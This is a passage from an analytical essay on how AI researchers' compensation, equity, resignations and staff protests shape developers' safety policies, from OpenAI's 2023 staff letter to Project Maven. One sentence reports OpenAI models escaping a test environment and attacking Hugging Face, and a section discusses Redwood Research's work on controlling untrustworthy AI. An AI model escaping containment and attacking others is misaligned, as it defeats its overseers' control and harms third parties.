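Meta's enormous offers to top researchers could include the premium that the wage model predicts for a weak safety policy. But Meta also had to make up for lost prestige, because its models lagged behind the best ones in 2025, and anyone who left OpenAI would expect compensation for the shares they gave up. The reported packages don't show how much of the money, if any, compensated researchers for Meta's safety policy.

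There seem to be no comparable public figures on hiring or departures at xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX's share offering in June 2026 made about 4,400 of its 22,000 employees millionaires, but most of them work on rockets and satellites. Without public data on xAI's researchers, the company can't serve as evidence for either side.

### Prestige and the small number of safety staff

Money and prestige are hard to separate, because the companies with the best models also tend to have the most valuable shares. The DeepMind employees who talked to Nolan in 2026 mentioned both. Separating prestige from safety would require a developer that became much safer and fell behind as a result. Karnofsky expected such a company to lose recruits.

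Computing power is the part of prestige that a company can most easily buy. It was already a recruiting tool when Lazzaro wrote in 2024, and the amounts have grown since. Anthropic needs about $70.7 billion to cover its commitments for computing and infrastructure in the year from September 2026, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. That is more than $13 million for each of its 5,300 employees, though much of the computing power will serve customers rather than research, and researchers won't share it equally. Still, a researcher who leaves for a small safety institute gives up experiments that the institute could never afford, and the institute can't make up for this with a better safety policy.

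Prestige also affects which researchers have bargaining power inside a company. The people whose departure would hurt most are those who know how to train the next model, and few of them work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a rough estimate that the number of people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". If the plane had 350 seats and every passenger worked for Anthropic, they would make up less than 7% of the company's staff in September 2026. Because they work for several companies, the typical share must be lower.

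That estimate depends on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who builds the classifiers that block dangerous requests is doing safety work, even if her team belongs to the product department, and companies rarely publish figures that would settle the question. If Olson is even roughly right, though, a company could lose its whole safety team and still train its next model on time. A threat to leave becomes much more serious when the model builders, who have the most prestige to lose, join in.

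### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's staff are a good recent example of how equity can work for and against safety. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. According to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on CNN's, about 5,100 of its 5,300 employees then held shares worth more than $1 million. Up to 2,800 had more than $10 million, and about 600 had more than $100 million.

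These totals don't separate vested from unvested shares, so they don't show how much people would lose by resigning. But the head of the firm that compiled the figures said that few people had left Anthropic, and that the prospect of missing out on this money had definitely deterred staff from leaving. This is a less flattering explanation for Anthropic's high retention than commitment to its mission. Still, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested.

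Unusually, employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. They could sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, at least 60 days ahead for many of them. The prospectus, the document that describes the offering to investors, spreads further sales over most of 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

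Unlike vesting, these limits on selling apply to former employees as well as current ones. A researcher who resigns keeps her vested shares but is still bound by the limits. Somebody with $10 million in vested shares could have sold $1 million on the first day and may be able to sell another $3.5 million within months. She can then afford to resign over a safety dispute, which she might not have risked when she couldn't sell her shares. The share offering may therefore make it easier for the longest-serving employees to leave, because they have had the most time to vest.

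It may also make them less eager to argue for caution while they stay. If a delayed release lowers the share price by 10%, an employee with $10 million in shares loses $1 million. If her v_i is $200,000, that loss equals the value she places on safety over five years. She may still support the delay, particularly if she thinks an accident would hurt the shares more, but she and nearly all her colleagues would bear part of its cost.

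Anthropic's managers seem worried about something similar. Axios reported that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. One candidate recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Two former employees said the interview had not always included this question, though posts on an anonymous workplace site suggest candidates were already getting it in 2025.

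It is easy to ask candidates how they would feel if their stock became worthless, and just as easy for them to give the answer the company wants. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies, which the founder of one coaching company said makes sense if "now your salary goes up by $200,000". One candidate wrote online that they had told Anthropic a worthless stock would upset them, and that they thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Other candidates can read that post and answer differently.

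Employees' pledges to give shares to charity complicate the incentives further. Anthropic matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and those from newer employees one to one. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach $53 billion. Much of this will probably go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

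An employee who has pledged her shares gains less personally when the price rises, which should make a costly delay easier for her to accept. But the charities she supports lose money if the price falls. If she pledged $1 million in shares and Anthropic added $3 million, a 10% fall costs them $400,000. An employee who wants to fund safety research may therefore hope for the commercial success of a company whose products worry her. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares, but UNN points out that these pledges are revocable and not legally binding. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering.

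One part of the prospectus does support the idea that safety helps with hiring. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that the founders present their commitment to the mission as a competitive advantage in attracting talented people, and warn that drifting away from it could damage the company's culture. This is stronger evidence than a remark on a podcast, since investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. But companies list almost every risk they can think of in such documents, and the mission is broad enough to be compatible with many changes in safety policy.

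### The letter that brought Altman back

Staff with valuable shares had already used their power once, at OpenAI in November 2023. A non-profit board controlled the company and was supposed to put its mission ahead of profit. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, about the strongest step it could take to control the company. By Sunday evening he had decided to join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and on Monday a letter began to circulate among staff.

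More than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter calling for the remaining directors to resign and Altman to return when Fox Business published *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747, or 97% of the staff, by the end of the day. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). If the board refused, the signatories wrote, they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman to Microsoft (Personnel Today), a threat a little weaker than a promise to leave but one the board could hardly ignore.

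Microsoft made OpenAI employees' threat to quit believable by guaranteeing a job to anyone who left. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match their pay. Quitting would normally have put their income and standing at risk, but now they could expect to keep their salaries and move with their colleagues to a company with plenty of computing power. Few researchers who protest about safety will get such an offer.

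The board held out through Monday, but by Wednesday Altman was returning with a new board. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain had ended the attempt to remove him. Investors had also pressed the directors to give way, and the staff's threat to leave made the investors' position much stronger, because OpenAI would have been worth little without people to build its models.

People still disagree about why nearly everyone signed, but one explanation is money. Fortune (2023) reported that employees were in the middle of selling shares at a company valuation of $86 billion and that the buyers had not yet sent the money. Its reporter also understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter. If OpenAI collapsed, the sale would probably fail too, so bringing Altman back was the best way to save it. Leaving for Microsoft might have cost the staff a great deal,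 but they wouldn't have to leave if the board believed their threat.

Others described loyalty. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united and that without Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss Altman a few days earlier, also signed. He said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and wanted to reunite the company. He presumably knew about the share sale when he voted against Altman, so money is a poor explanation for his change of mind.

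In the letter, the signatories blamed the directors, who they said "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". A researcher who worried about safety could have signed for this reason. The board had removed the chief executive with little explanation to staff. Its decision nearly destroyed the company, and it is not obvious that this made the company safer.

We can't tell from the number of signatures which motive mattered most, because any of the three would lead someone to sign. Staff probably also felt pressure from their colleagues. Once 500 names were on the list, anybody who refused would stand out, so the last 200 signatures are probably weaker evidence of what people believed than the first 200. Whatever their motives, the staff defeated a board that was trying to control its chief executive, and Altman was still running OpenAI in 2026.

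Anthropic's employees may have a more formal way to do something similar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a special class of shares that lets employees vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, employees could decide a dispute between the founders and the trustees over a costly safety measure, and more than half of them held over $10 million in Anthropic shares at the time of the offering.

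## Researchers who leave for a rival company

OpenAI's staff got their way in November 2023 by threatening to leave together, but safety researchers usually leave one at a time. When one joins a rival, the new employer gains her knowledge and working habits, and perhaps a better reputation for safety. The old employer can change whatever she objected to, replace her, or carry on without her. Such moves make the industry safer only if the new employer gains more than the old one loses, or if the old one improves its policy in response.

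### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's response

Leike explained his reasons in a series of posts on X after he left OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He wanted much more of its effort to go into preparing for the next models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, he said his superalignment team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, spread over four years. Fortune later reported that the team never got what it was promised.

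So OpenAI knew fairly precisely what would have satisfied people like Leike. Instead, it disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work across the company.

Altman and Brockman answered Leike in public that weekend. They wrote that they didn't yet know when future models would be safe enough to release, and that it would be fine if working this out delayed releases. Within two weeks of Leike's resignation, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on critical safety decisions. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported that Altman and three other directors would lead the committee, which also included five senior employees. It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards, after which OpenAI would publish the recommendations it adopted. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it was already training its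 next flagship model.

Given the timing, Leike's resignation probably helped prompt OpenAI to form the committee, and Altman and Brockman were plainly replying to him. But OpenAI was also facing criticism over its exit agreements, and a company about to finish a much stronger model might review its safeguards anyway. The committee also required few new resources, since its members already worked for OpenAI or sat on its board, whereas giving the superalignment team its promised computing power would have taken chips away from products.

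### Did the committee delay any releases?

The committee became more independent over the next few months. Altman left it in September 2024, and Zico Kolter became its chair. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined OpenAI's board in August. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When a journalist asked why Altman had left the committee, a spokesperson declined to comment.

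There seems to be no public example of the committee using this power in the year after Leike left, and OpenAI's behaviour in early 2025 doesn't suggest that the company had become more patient. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. In April it released GPT-4.1 with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, a description that the company called unfair.

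The committee may still have done some good. If it privately asked for better safeguards and got them in time, the model would have come out on schedule and nobody outside the company would know. But Altman and Brockman had specifically said that they would accept delays. There is no public sign that Leike's resignation delayed any model, though it probably helped bring about the committee.

### What Anthropic gained

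By hiring Leike, Anthropic got someone who could continue a research programme he had been running at OpenAI. When he joined, he listed three topics, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*. The first was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. The second was weak-to-strong generalization, which means using a weaker model to train a stronger one, as practice for when people have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The third was getting AI systems to do alignment research.

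Anthropic could have learned a good deal about these topics from published papers. But papers rarely describe failed experiments and don't teach anyone how to run a team, so that kind of knowledge spreads mostly when people change jobs.

Leike may also have made it easier for Anthropic to recruit other people. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over Leike's alignment work in May and was one of the five employees on the new committee. In August he left for Anthropic too.

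Schulman said he left OpenAI for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on work, and he denied that OpenAI had supported alignment research too little. After only about six months, he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab, whose founder, Mira Murati, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer. A company can therefore quickly lose any advantage it gains by hiring a famous researcher.

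Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026. In her three years at OpenAI she had founded a research team called Model Policy, and in her last year she led the work on how a chatbot should respond when a user becomes emotionally dependent on it or shows signs of a mental health crisis. Some users had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and several families had sued. At Anthropic she reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

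One prominent move could make the next one easier, because people like to work for someone they know and respect. But Vallone stayed at OpenAI for well over a year after Leike left, and The Decoder gives no reason for her decision. If she left over a safety policy, OpenAI may know which one, but outsiders can't check whether the company changed it.

### OpenAI hires from Anthropic

Safety researchers also move the other way. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, with base pay of up to $555,000 a year, to make sure the company develops and releases its models safely and to prepare for the risks they pose. In early February Altman announced that the job had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

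OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead AI safety, and Altman called him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro wrote that AI could bring great benefits but also "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Although he was openly worried about AI, he left the company with the stronger reputation for safety. He may have thought he could do more good where fewer people shared his worries, or he may have just wanted a bigger job.

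OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2024 it moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. By then several teams shared the preparedness work, so the advertisement suggests that OpenAI wanted one person in charge again.

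The salary attracted a lot of attention, but it was much smaller than Meta's largest offers of 2025. Scandinaro's total pay is probably much higher than his base pay, because OpenAI also gives its staff equity. OpenAI filled the job in only about two months. A company that can replace a safety leader this easily has little reason to make an expensive change when one resigns.

The hire could still be a small example of a race to the top, if OpenAI wanted Scandinaro because Anthropic had made safety expertise look valuable. Tang quotes Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who thought Anthropic's work on guardrails had helped it sell to businesses. If that was the value OpenAI saw, it was responding mainly to customers. It could also have wanted a better answer for regulators, or just a good head of preparedness.

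Six months later, in August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that the leaders of the work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity.

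The spokesperson's statement doesn't mention Scandinaro, so it is unclear what he was in charge of by then. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made a lasting concession to people who care about safety in either version of events. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI recruited a leader for a team and dissolved it half a year later, whereas OpenAI's account is that the team survived but its leaders reported to somebody else.

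Anthropic didn't visibly respond to losing Scandinaro. The reasons it gave for revising its safety policy later that month had nothing to do with hiring.

### Can a policy be traced to a person who moved?

No one can clearly trace a written safety policy to the moves of Leike, Schulman, Vallone and Scandinaro. An outsider would need a document that credits the newcomer, or an unusual practice that only the old employer had and that appeared at the new one soon after the newcomer arrived. Leike's research topics are the closest thing to such evidence, but they don't set rules for when to release a model.

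Individuals do shape these documents. According to a spokesperson, Candela was closely involved in preparing the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, had led the writing of the safety reports the company published with each major launch. But both did this work at OpenAI, and neither is known to have taken it to a rival.

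A rival also doesn't need to hire anyone to copy a published framework, because it can download the document and adapt it in a few weeks. Much of the rest is confidential, and a researcher who took internal documents to her new employer could get them both sued. The most useful things she can legally bring are therefore skills and judgement, which improve how a company tests its models without necessarily changing its written policy. So a lack of traces in written policies is only weak evidence that researchers who move have no influence.

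The best example of departures leading to a written policy is Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI and whose framework came out about three months before OpenAI's. But they controlled the company's rules because they had started it, so they had much more say than someone who joins a large developer as one of hundreds of researchers.

### The selection effect

When worried researchers leave a company, they also change the mix of people who remain. Suppose that a company employs 100 researchers, 20 of whom are worried about safety. Ten of the worried ones leave, and the company replaces them, but only one in ten of the replacements is worried. The company now has 11 worried researchers, the ten who stayed and one newcomer. In general,

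worried researchers afterwards = W − L × (1 − q)

where W is the number of worried researchers at the start, L is the number of them who leave, and q is the share of worried people among their replacements. The number falls whenever q is less than 1. Even if the replacements were as worried as the original staff, with q at 20%, only 12 would remain.

If half of the worried researchers leave every year, the number drops from 20 to 11, then to about 6, then to about 3. That is too pessimistic, because other people leave as well and some of their replacements will be worried. If a fifth of the unworried researchers also leave each year, the number settles at about four. This is well below the ten that one would expect from the recruits alone, since the worried recruits keep leaving too. (All these numbers are invented.)

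Like sorting, these departures make a weak safety policy easier to keep. They also remove the people who would have argued for a better one in meetings, which is the loss Hirschman worried about. Twenty people can check each other's work and support a colleague who objects to a launch, which is harder for four people spread across a large company who may not even know about each other.

The effect on the industry depends on where the ten go. If Anthropic already has 60 worried researchers and hires all ten, they probably make less difference there than they did at a company with 20. But Anthropic may turn away other worried candidates to make room for them, some of whom may take the empty jobs at the old company. That would raise q and undo part of the harm. Scandinaro's move had a similar effect, since it took a worried researcher from a company with many of them to one that had been losing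 them.

### OpenAI's safety staff since 2024

The closest thing to hard data is an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people there had worked on long-term AI safety, meaning the control of future systems that could match or surpass people. By August, only about 16 were left, a loss of nearly half within months.

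Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his count depends on who qualifies as long-term safety staff. It also doesn't account for replacements. He acknowledged that some members of the superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI also employs other people who work on the safety of its current models. The company replied that it was proud of its record on safety and welcomed rigorous debate.

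He described individual decisions to leave rather than an organised protest: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." He thought the people focused mainly on long-term safety had become increasingly marginal and found it harder to publish research on the risks. If he was right, each departure would have left those who remained with fewer allies, making the next departure more likely.

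Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for human-level AI, resigned in October 2024, and the company disbanded his team. By April 2025, only two of the five employees who had joined the Safety and Security Committee still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

In February 2026 OpenAI also ended its Mission Alignment team, which had promoted the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Joshua Achiam, who led the team, became chief futurist. By August he had left OpenAI, as had safety leader Johannes Heidecke and head of ethics Chloe Bakalar, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

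Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week that February. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who published a two-page resignation letter with footnotes. The people who left had different reasons, so it would be wrong to treat all four departures as protests against their employers' safety policies.

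Ending a team doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work, since its members may continue the same projects elsewhere in the company. After the Preparedness team ended, Constantin thought that nobody had lost a job but that no single team could now see all the risks together. When a team is split up, its members also lose a manager who can ask for staff and computing power for their work.

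### "Ten people on the inside"

If departures weaken a company's safety staff, perhaps worried researchers should stay. The best-known case for staying is "Ten people on the inside", a January 2025 essay by Buck Shlegeris. He runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Shlegeris imagined a developer in a hurry, whose leaders care little about the risks, and asked what roughly ten worried employees could still achieve there.

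He answered that they could do things that need few resources and little cooperation from anyone else, such as monitoring how the company's own staff use its models or using the models to do safety research. He thought such a group might get around 3% of the company's computing power.

In the discussion that followed, he said that he usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depended on their skills. The advice didn't apply to Anthropic, where many others would do the work anyway. As with the selection effect, one more worried researcher matters much more where there are only ten than where there are 70.

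Critics thought that Shlegeris was far too optimistic about how much computing power the group would get. At a developer with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's, 3% of the computing power would cost about $2.1 billion a year, or $210 million for each of the ten people. Reckless managers seem unlikely to give that much to a project they don't care about. One critic suggested that 0.3% was more realistic and would still let the group do useful research.

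They also doubted that safety measures could avoid interfering with other people's work. A large AI company runs complicated systems, and almost any change to them makes somebody's job harder. The critic who argued this most strongly allowed one possible exception, reviewing records of how staff had used a model instead of blocking anything in real time. Several people agreed that ten people chosen for determination and political skill would achieve much more than ten average safety researchers.

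OpenAI's history gives the critics some support. OpenAI had publicly promised Leike and Sutskever computing power, and even they struggled to get enough. Ten employees with no famous leader and no such promise would presumably find it harder, although they would also ask for less.

Shlegeris and his critics also disagreed about why safety researchers leave. In his experience, most had found the company unpleasant to work at and expected to do better research elsewhere, and few criticised it publicly afterwards. Someone else counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One former employee said he had left largely because he didn't trust OpenAI's leaders, not because of its safety policies. An employer can hardly respond to a resignation like that by changing a policy.

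### Staying and speaking out

A researcher can speak out without leaving. In 2025, people on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued over whether staff who want a worldwide halt to the race for superintelligence should say so publicly while keeping their jobs.

Supporters of speaking out argued that politicians hear AI might be dangerous, but rarely hear the people who build it ask for everyone to stop, themselves included. Politicians therefore conclude that the danger can't be serious. If even a dozen respected employees at one company publicly called for a stop, that could make it easier for others to do so. A safety researcher who gives cheerful interviews about her work, while privately thinking the whole situation is insane, may reassure people who ought to be worried. Supporters said that if her employer won't let her say what she thinks, she should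 resign and give that as the reason.

One safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that a halt was politically unrealistic and that safety staff disagree about it. The researcher would be surprised if more than 50 people, out of thousands at the big developers, took part. A public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy the colleagues whose help safety staff need, the researcher argued, so a well-written internal memo would probably achieve more. The researcher thought that an occasional remark carried little risk of dismissal, but that somebody who kept giving inflammatory interviews after being told to stop might well be fired.

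When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two current employees publicly confirmed some of his claims, Fortune (2026) reported. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's work on alignment science. Still, Mowshowitz says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies generally discourage their staff from talking about such fears, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by refusing permission. He thinks refusals are especially common at Anthropic.

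One advantage of speaking out over moving quietly to a rival is that the employer learns why the researcher is unhappy. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. He therefore wants more employees to object loudly and some to quit publicly. His account of what managers fear is plausible, but he is an advocate for this kind of pressure.

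### The argument over quitting in late 2026

By late 2026 more people were resigning in public, including Robinson. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants. He wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*) and that the companies needed a different culture as well as better rules. Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

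The blogger Scott Alexander thought that the enthusiasm for quitting had gone too far. In a LessWrong post called "Against SURA", he coined the abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander describes SURA's supporters as thinking that employees who take the danger seriously should quit whatever their role, even if their company is better than its competitors, and that companies and countries should also stop, whether or not anyone else does.

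Alexander supports a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, a good outcome depends on how the companies handle very powerful systems, and they will handle them better if some of their employees understand the dangers. Telling those employees to quit weakens the companies in the more likely scenario, and he suspects it doesn't raise the chance of a pause.

A little arithmetic shows why intelligent people can disagree about this so strongly. Let p be the chance of a worldwide pause, and s the chance that things go well without one. Assume, generously, that a pause always ends well. The total chance of a good outcome is then

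p + (1 − p) × s

Suppose that a wave of resignations raises p by a small amount a and lowers s by a small amount b. The total goes up if

a × (1 − s) > b × (1 − p)

Alexander puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25%. If the chance of a pause is 10% (an invented figure), s must be about 72%. Resignations then help only if they raise the chance of a pause by more than about three times as much as they reduce s. If s is only 10%, they help if they raise the chance of a pause by more than they reduce s. So someone very pessimistic about the companies' plans has more reason to quit, even if she agrees with Alexander about everything else.

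Alexander thinks a really good effort by the companies, without a pause, would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "incredibly wild" to expect one developer to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

Mowshowitz objects to the argument on different grounds. He agrees that it would be bad if every worried employee quit, but says one more resignation might still be good, since it raises public awareness and leaves most of the worried staff in place. In the terms above, he doubts that b is always positive. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway, because it would justify working on almost anything. He concedes that companies need a fallback in case there is no pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point.

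The evidence on awareness somewhat favours Mowshowitz. After Coxon's resignation, the pollster David Shor reported that the importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. The resignation came after the attack on Hugging Face, so it wasn't the only cause of the rise, and AI ranked only 22nd among 39 issues. More attention from voters could lead to new laws, but it doesn't show that any developer changed its safety policy to keep its staff.

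Moves like Leike's don't fit easily into this argument, because he went straight from one developer to another. Some campaigners see no merit in such moves. In June 2026 Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, said in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." Shlegeris's reasoning also counts against such moves, but because they take a safety researcher away from the company that has fewer of them. The case in favour depends mostly on how much better the research goes at the new employer, and on whether a safer developer at the frontier leads the others to adopt safer practices.

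One OpenAI researcher has tried a compromise by staying at the company but refusing to work on anything that directly makes the models more capable. The researcher says there have been many opportunities to break this pledge. It is hard to decide what the pledge covers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as safety research and then made chatbots useful enough to sell. A critic of the pledge argued that later alignment methods will also make models both safer and more capable, so anyone who strictly avoids improving the models will contribute little to their safety.

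## Staff letters against military uses

A company can usually reassign tasks that one researcher refuses, but this is harder when thousands of employees object to the same contract. Thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven in 2018, and the company then gave it up. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both companies to hold to two limits on military use that had brought a rival, Anthropic, into conflict with the Pentagon. The letter is the most direct test so far of whether staff can make developers match a rival's safety policy. Both companies signed contracts with the Pentagon despite it.

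### Project Maven

In Maven, Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. The analysis fed into the military's process for choosing targets, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google insisted at the time that the work was for "non-offensive" purposes, Fortune (2018) reported, but software that recognises things in drone footage could plausibly help someone decide whom to kill.

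By mid-April 2018, a month after Google's Project Maven contract with the Pentagon became public, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it. Several resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI Principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In October, it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon contract for cloud computing.

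The answers to most of the five questions for telling influence from coincidence suggest that staff pressure affected Google's decision not to renew its Project Maven contract. Google made the decision about three months after its involvement became news. Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, so Google more or less gave the pressure as its reason. Bad publicity outside the company probably contributed too, though the staff's letter added to that publicity.

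The concession cost Google little money, though. Greene had told employees that the contract was worth about $9 million. If replacing an AI engineer cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), losing 30 of them, or 1% of those who had signed, would have cost Google as much in one year as the whole contract brought in. Google may have hoped for bigger military contracts later, in which case the concession would have cost it more.

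Google also had to consider researchers it might want to hire. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, 59% of respondents supported Google's decision to leave Maven and 9% opposed it. A company that defended the contract would probably have met with disapproval from many of the researchers it tried to recruit.

Outsiders won a similar concession in the same spring. About 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. According to Belfield, KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. This concession was even easier to make, since a university with no such plans would not have to change anything.

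### Employees as a veto player

Belfield explains such successes with the political science concept of a veto player, a person or group that can block a change by refusing to agree to it. He counts three veto players in the American dispute over military AI: the government, the managers of AI organisations, and their employees. When he wrote in 2020, few prominent AI organisations in the United States were developing autonomous weapons for the government. The government and some managers wanted closer collaboration, but a significant group of employees did not. He suspects that the government and the managers had thought they were negotiating only with each other and weren't prepared for employees to be a third player.

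According to the political scientist George Tsebelis, change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when they want very different things, and when each of them is united. Belfield thought the last two conditions largely held in 2018. There were only three players, but many employees wanted something quite different from what their managers and the Pentagon wanted, and the employees mostly agreed among themselves.

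A weakness of the account is that employees have no formal veto. Unlike the US Senate, which has the constitutional power to stop a bill, Google's employees can stop a contract only if the company can't carry it out without them or fears losing them. In Maven, the company needed engineers to do work for the Pentagon, so their refusal mattered. A large language model is different because the company has already built it for other customers. Making it available on a military network takes relatively few people, and the thousands who helped to train it can't withdraw their work.

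A veto also preserves the status quo. Maven was coming up for renewal, so Google could satisfy its staff by letting the contract run out. Once a company has signed a new contract, employees who object have to ask for a change, which both managers and the Pentagon can block.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that AI researchers, mainly at universities, could refuse to accept military money, publish results or form partnerships with defence firms, but that they risk their careers and funding if they do. The paper proposes compulsory risk reviews and protection for people who refuse. Google's employees had no such protection in 2018, and their veto worked only while managers feared them.

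### How long the pledge lasted

Google kept its pledge on weapons and surveillance for six years and eight months. In February 2025 it revised the AI Principles and removed the pledge from its public website. No protest on the scale of 2018 seems to have followed, even though the change affected the whole company rather than one contract.

One reason may be that Google had made protest harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had learned from the episode and cracked down on internal communication. It closed many mailing lists and an internal social network. She also thinks layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers' position, especially as companies hope AI might replace some engineers. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites some evidence that big AI companies in general have been doing more military work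 with less resistance from staff.

The Pentagon continued Maven. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and large companies, now supplies Maven Smart Systems, which helps military personnel identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Belfield had pointed out that Palantir is less vulnerable to public opinion than Google because it doesn't depend on consumers.

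The protest changed what Google did for nearly seven years, but it didn't stop the military from using AI in this way. Employees who only wanted to avoid contributing to that use got what they wanted. Preventing the use altogether required other suppliers to refuse as well, and the signatories of the 2026 letter tried to solve that problem.

### Anthropic's two refusals

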